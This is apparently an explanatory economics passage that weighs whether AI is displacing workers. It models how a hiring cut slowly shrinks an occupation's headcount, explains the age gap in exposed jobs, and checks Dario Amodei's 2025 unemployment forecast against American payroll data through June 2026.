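People who expect humans to keep finding work can easily explain these results. AI speeds up some tasks in a job and leaves others unchanged, as it did for radiologists, so employers still need the person. If half of all workers used chatbots and saved 3% of their time, as Danish workers did, the economy would save 1.5% of its labour over several years. Growth in demand could absorb that without a noticeable effect on employment.

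People who accept the John Henry argument can explain the same results by delay. Firms need time to buy software and rearrange work around it, as AT&T needed decades to replace its operators. Headcount also responds slowly even after employers have decided that they need fewer people. Suppose that an occupation has 1,000 workers, that a tenth leave each year, and that firms normally hire 100 replacements. Now firms hire only 70 a year and lay nobody off:

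| Years after the cut in hiring | Workers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 970 |
| 3 | 919 |
| 10 | 805 |
| Eventually | 700 |

Hiring in an occupation falls by 30% at once, but after three years employment is only 8% lower. A study of total headcount at that point would find a mild effect, even though the occupation was on its way to losing almost a third of its jobs.

A cut in hiring could also explain the age gap. Workers aged 22 to 25 are nearly all recent hires, so a cut reduces their numbers within four years but barely changes employment among 45-year-olds. The gap would appear even if AI could do the older workers' tasks just as well, so their stable employment is weaker evidence that they are safe than it seems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this and concluded that firms had cut employment of young workers in exposed jobs by more than a general hiring slowdown would explain,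 but their finding doesn't show what will happen to older workers.

The data so far do not support the boldest forecasts on either side. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Thirteen months later nothing like that had happened. Even in the most exposed American jobs, the number of the youngest workers was only 11% lower than in November 2022. His forecast runs until 2030, though, so only the one-year end of its range has failed.

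The shortfall in youth employment on American payrolls widened as the effects of interest rates and pandemic over-hiring faded. It should have begun to shrink if those were the only causes. Remote work and an oversupply of graduates remain possible explanations, since neither has faded.

The data also lag behind the technology. The American payroll data end in June 2026, and OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Pay and headcount among experienced workers in exposed jobs would be the most useful figures to watch. If AI is only keeping new workers out of these occupations, those figures should stay level while the workers age. If it can also do the experienced workers' tasks, their employment should start to fall behind that of similar workers in less exposed jobs, which hasn't happened so far.
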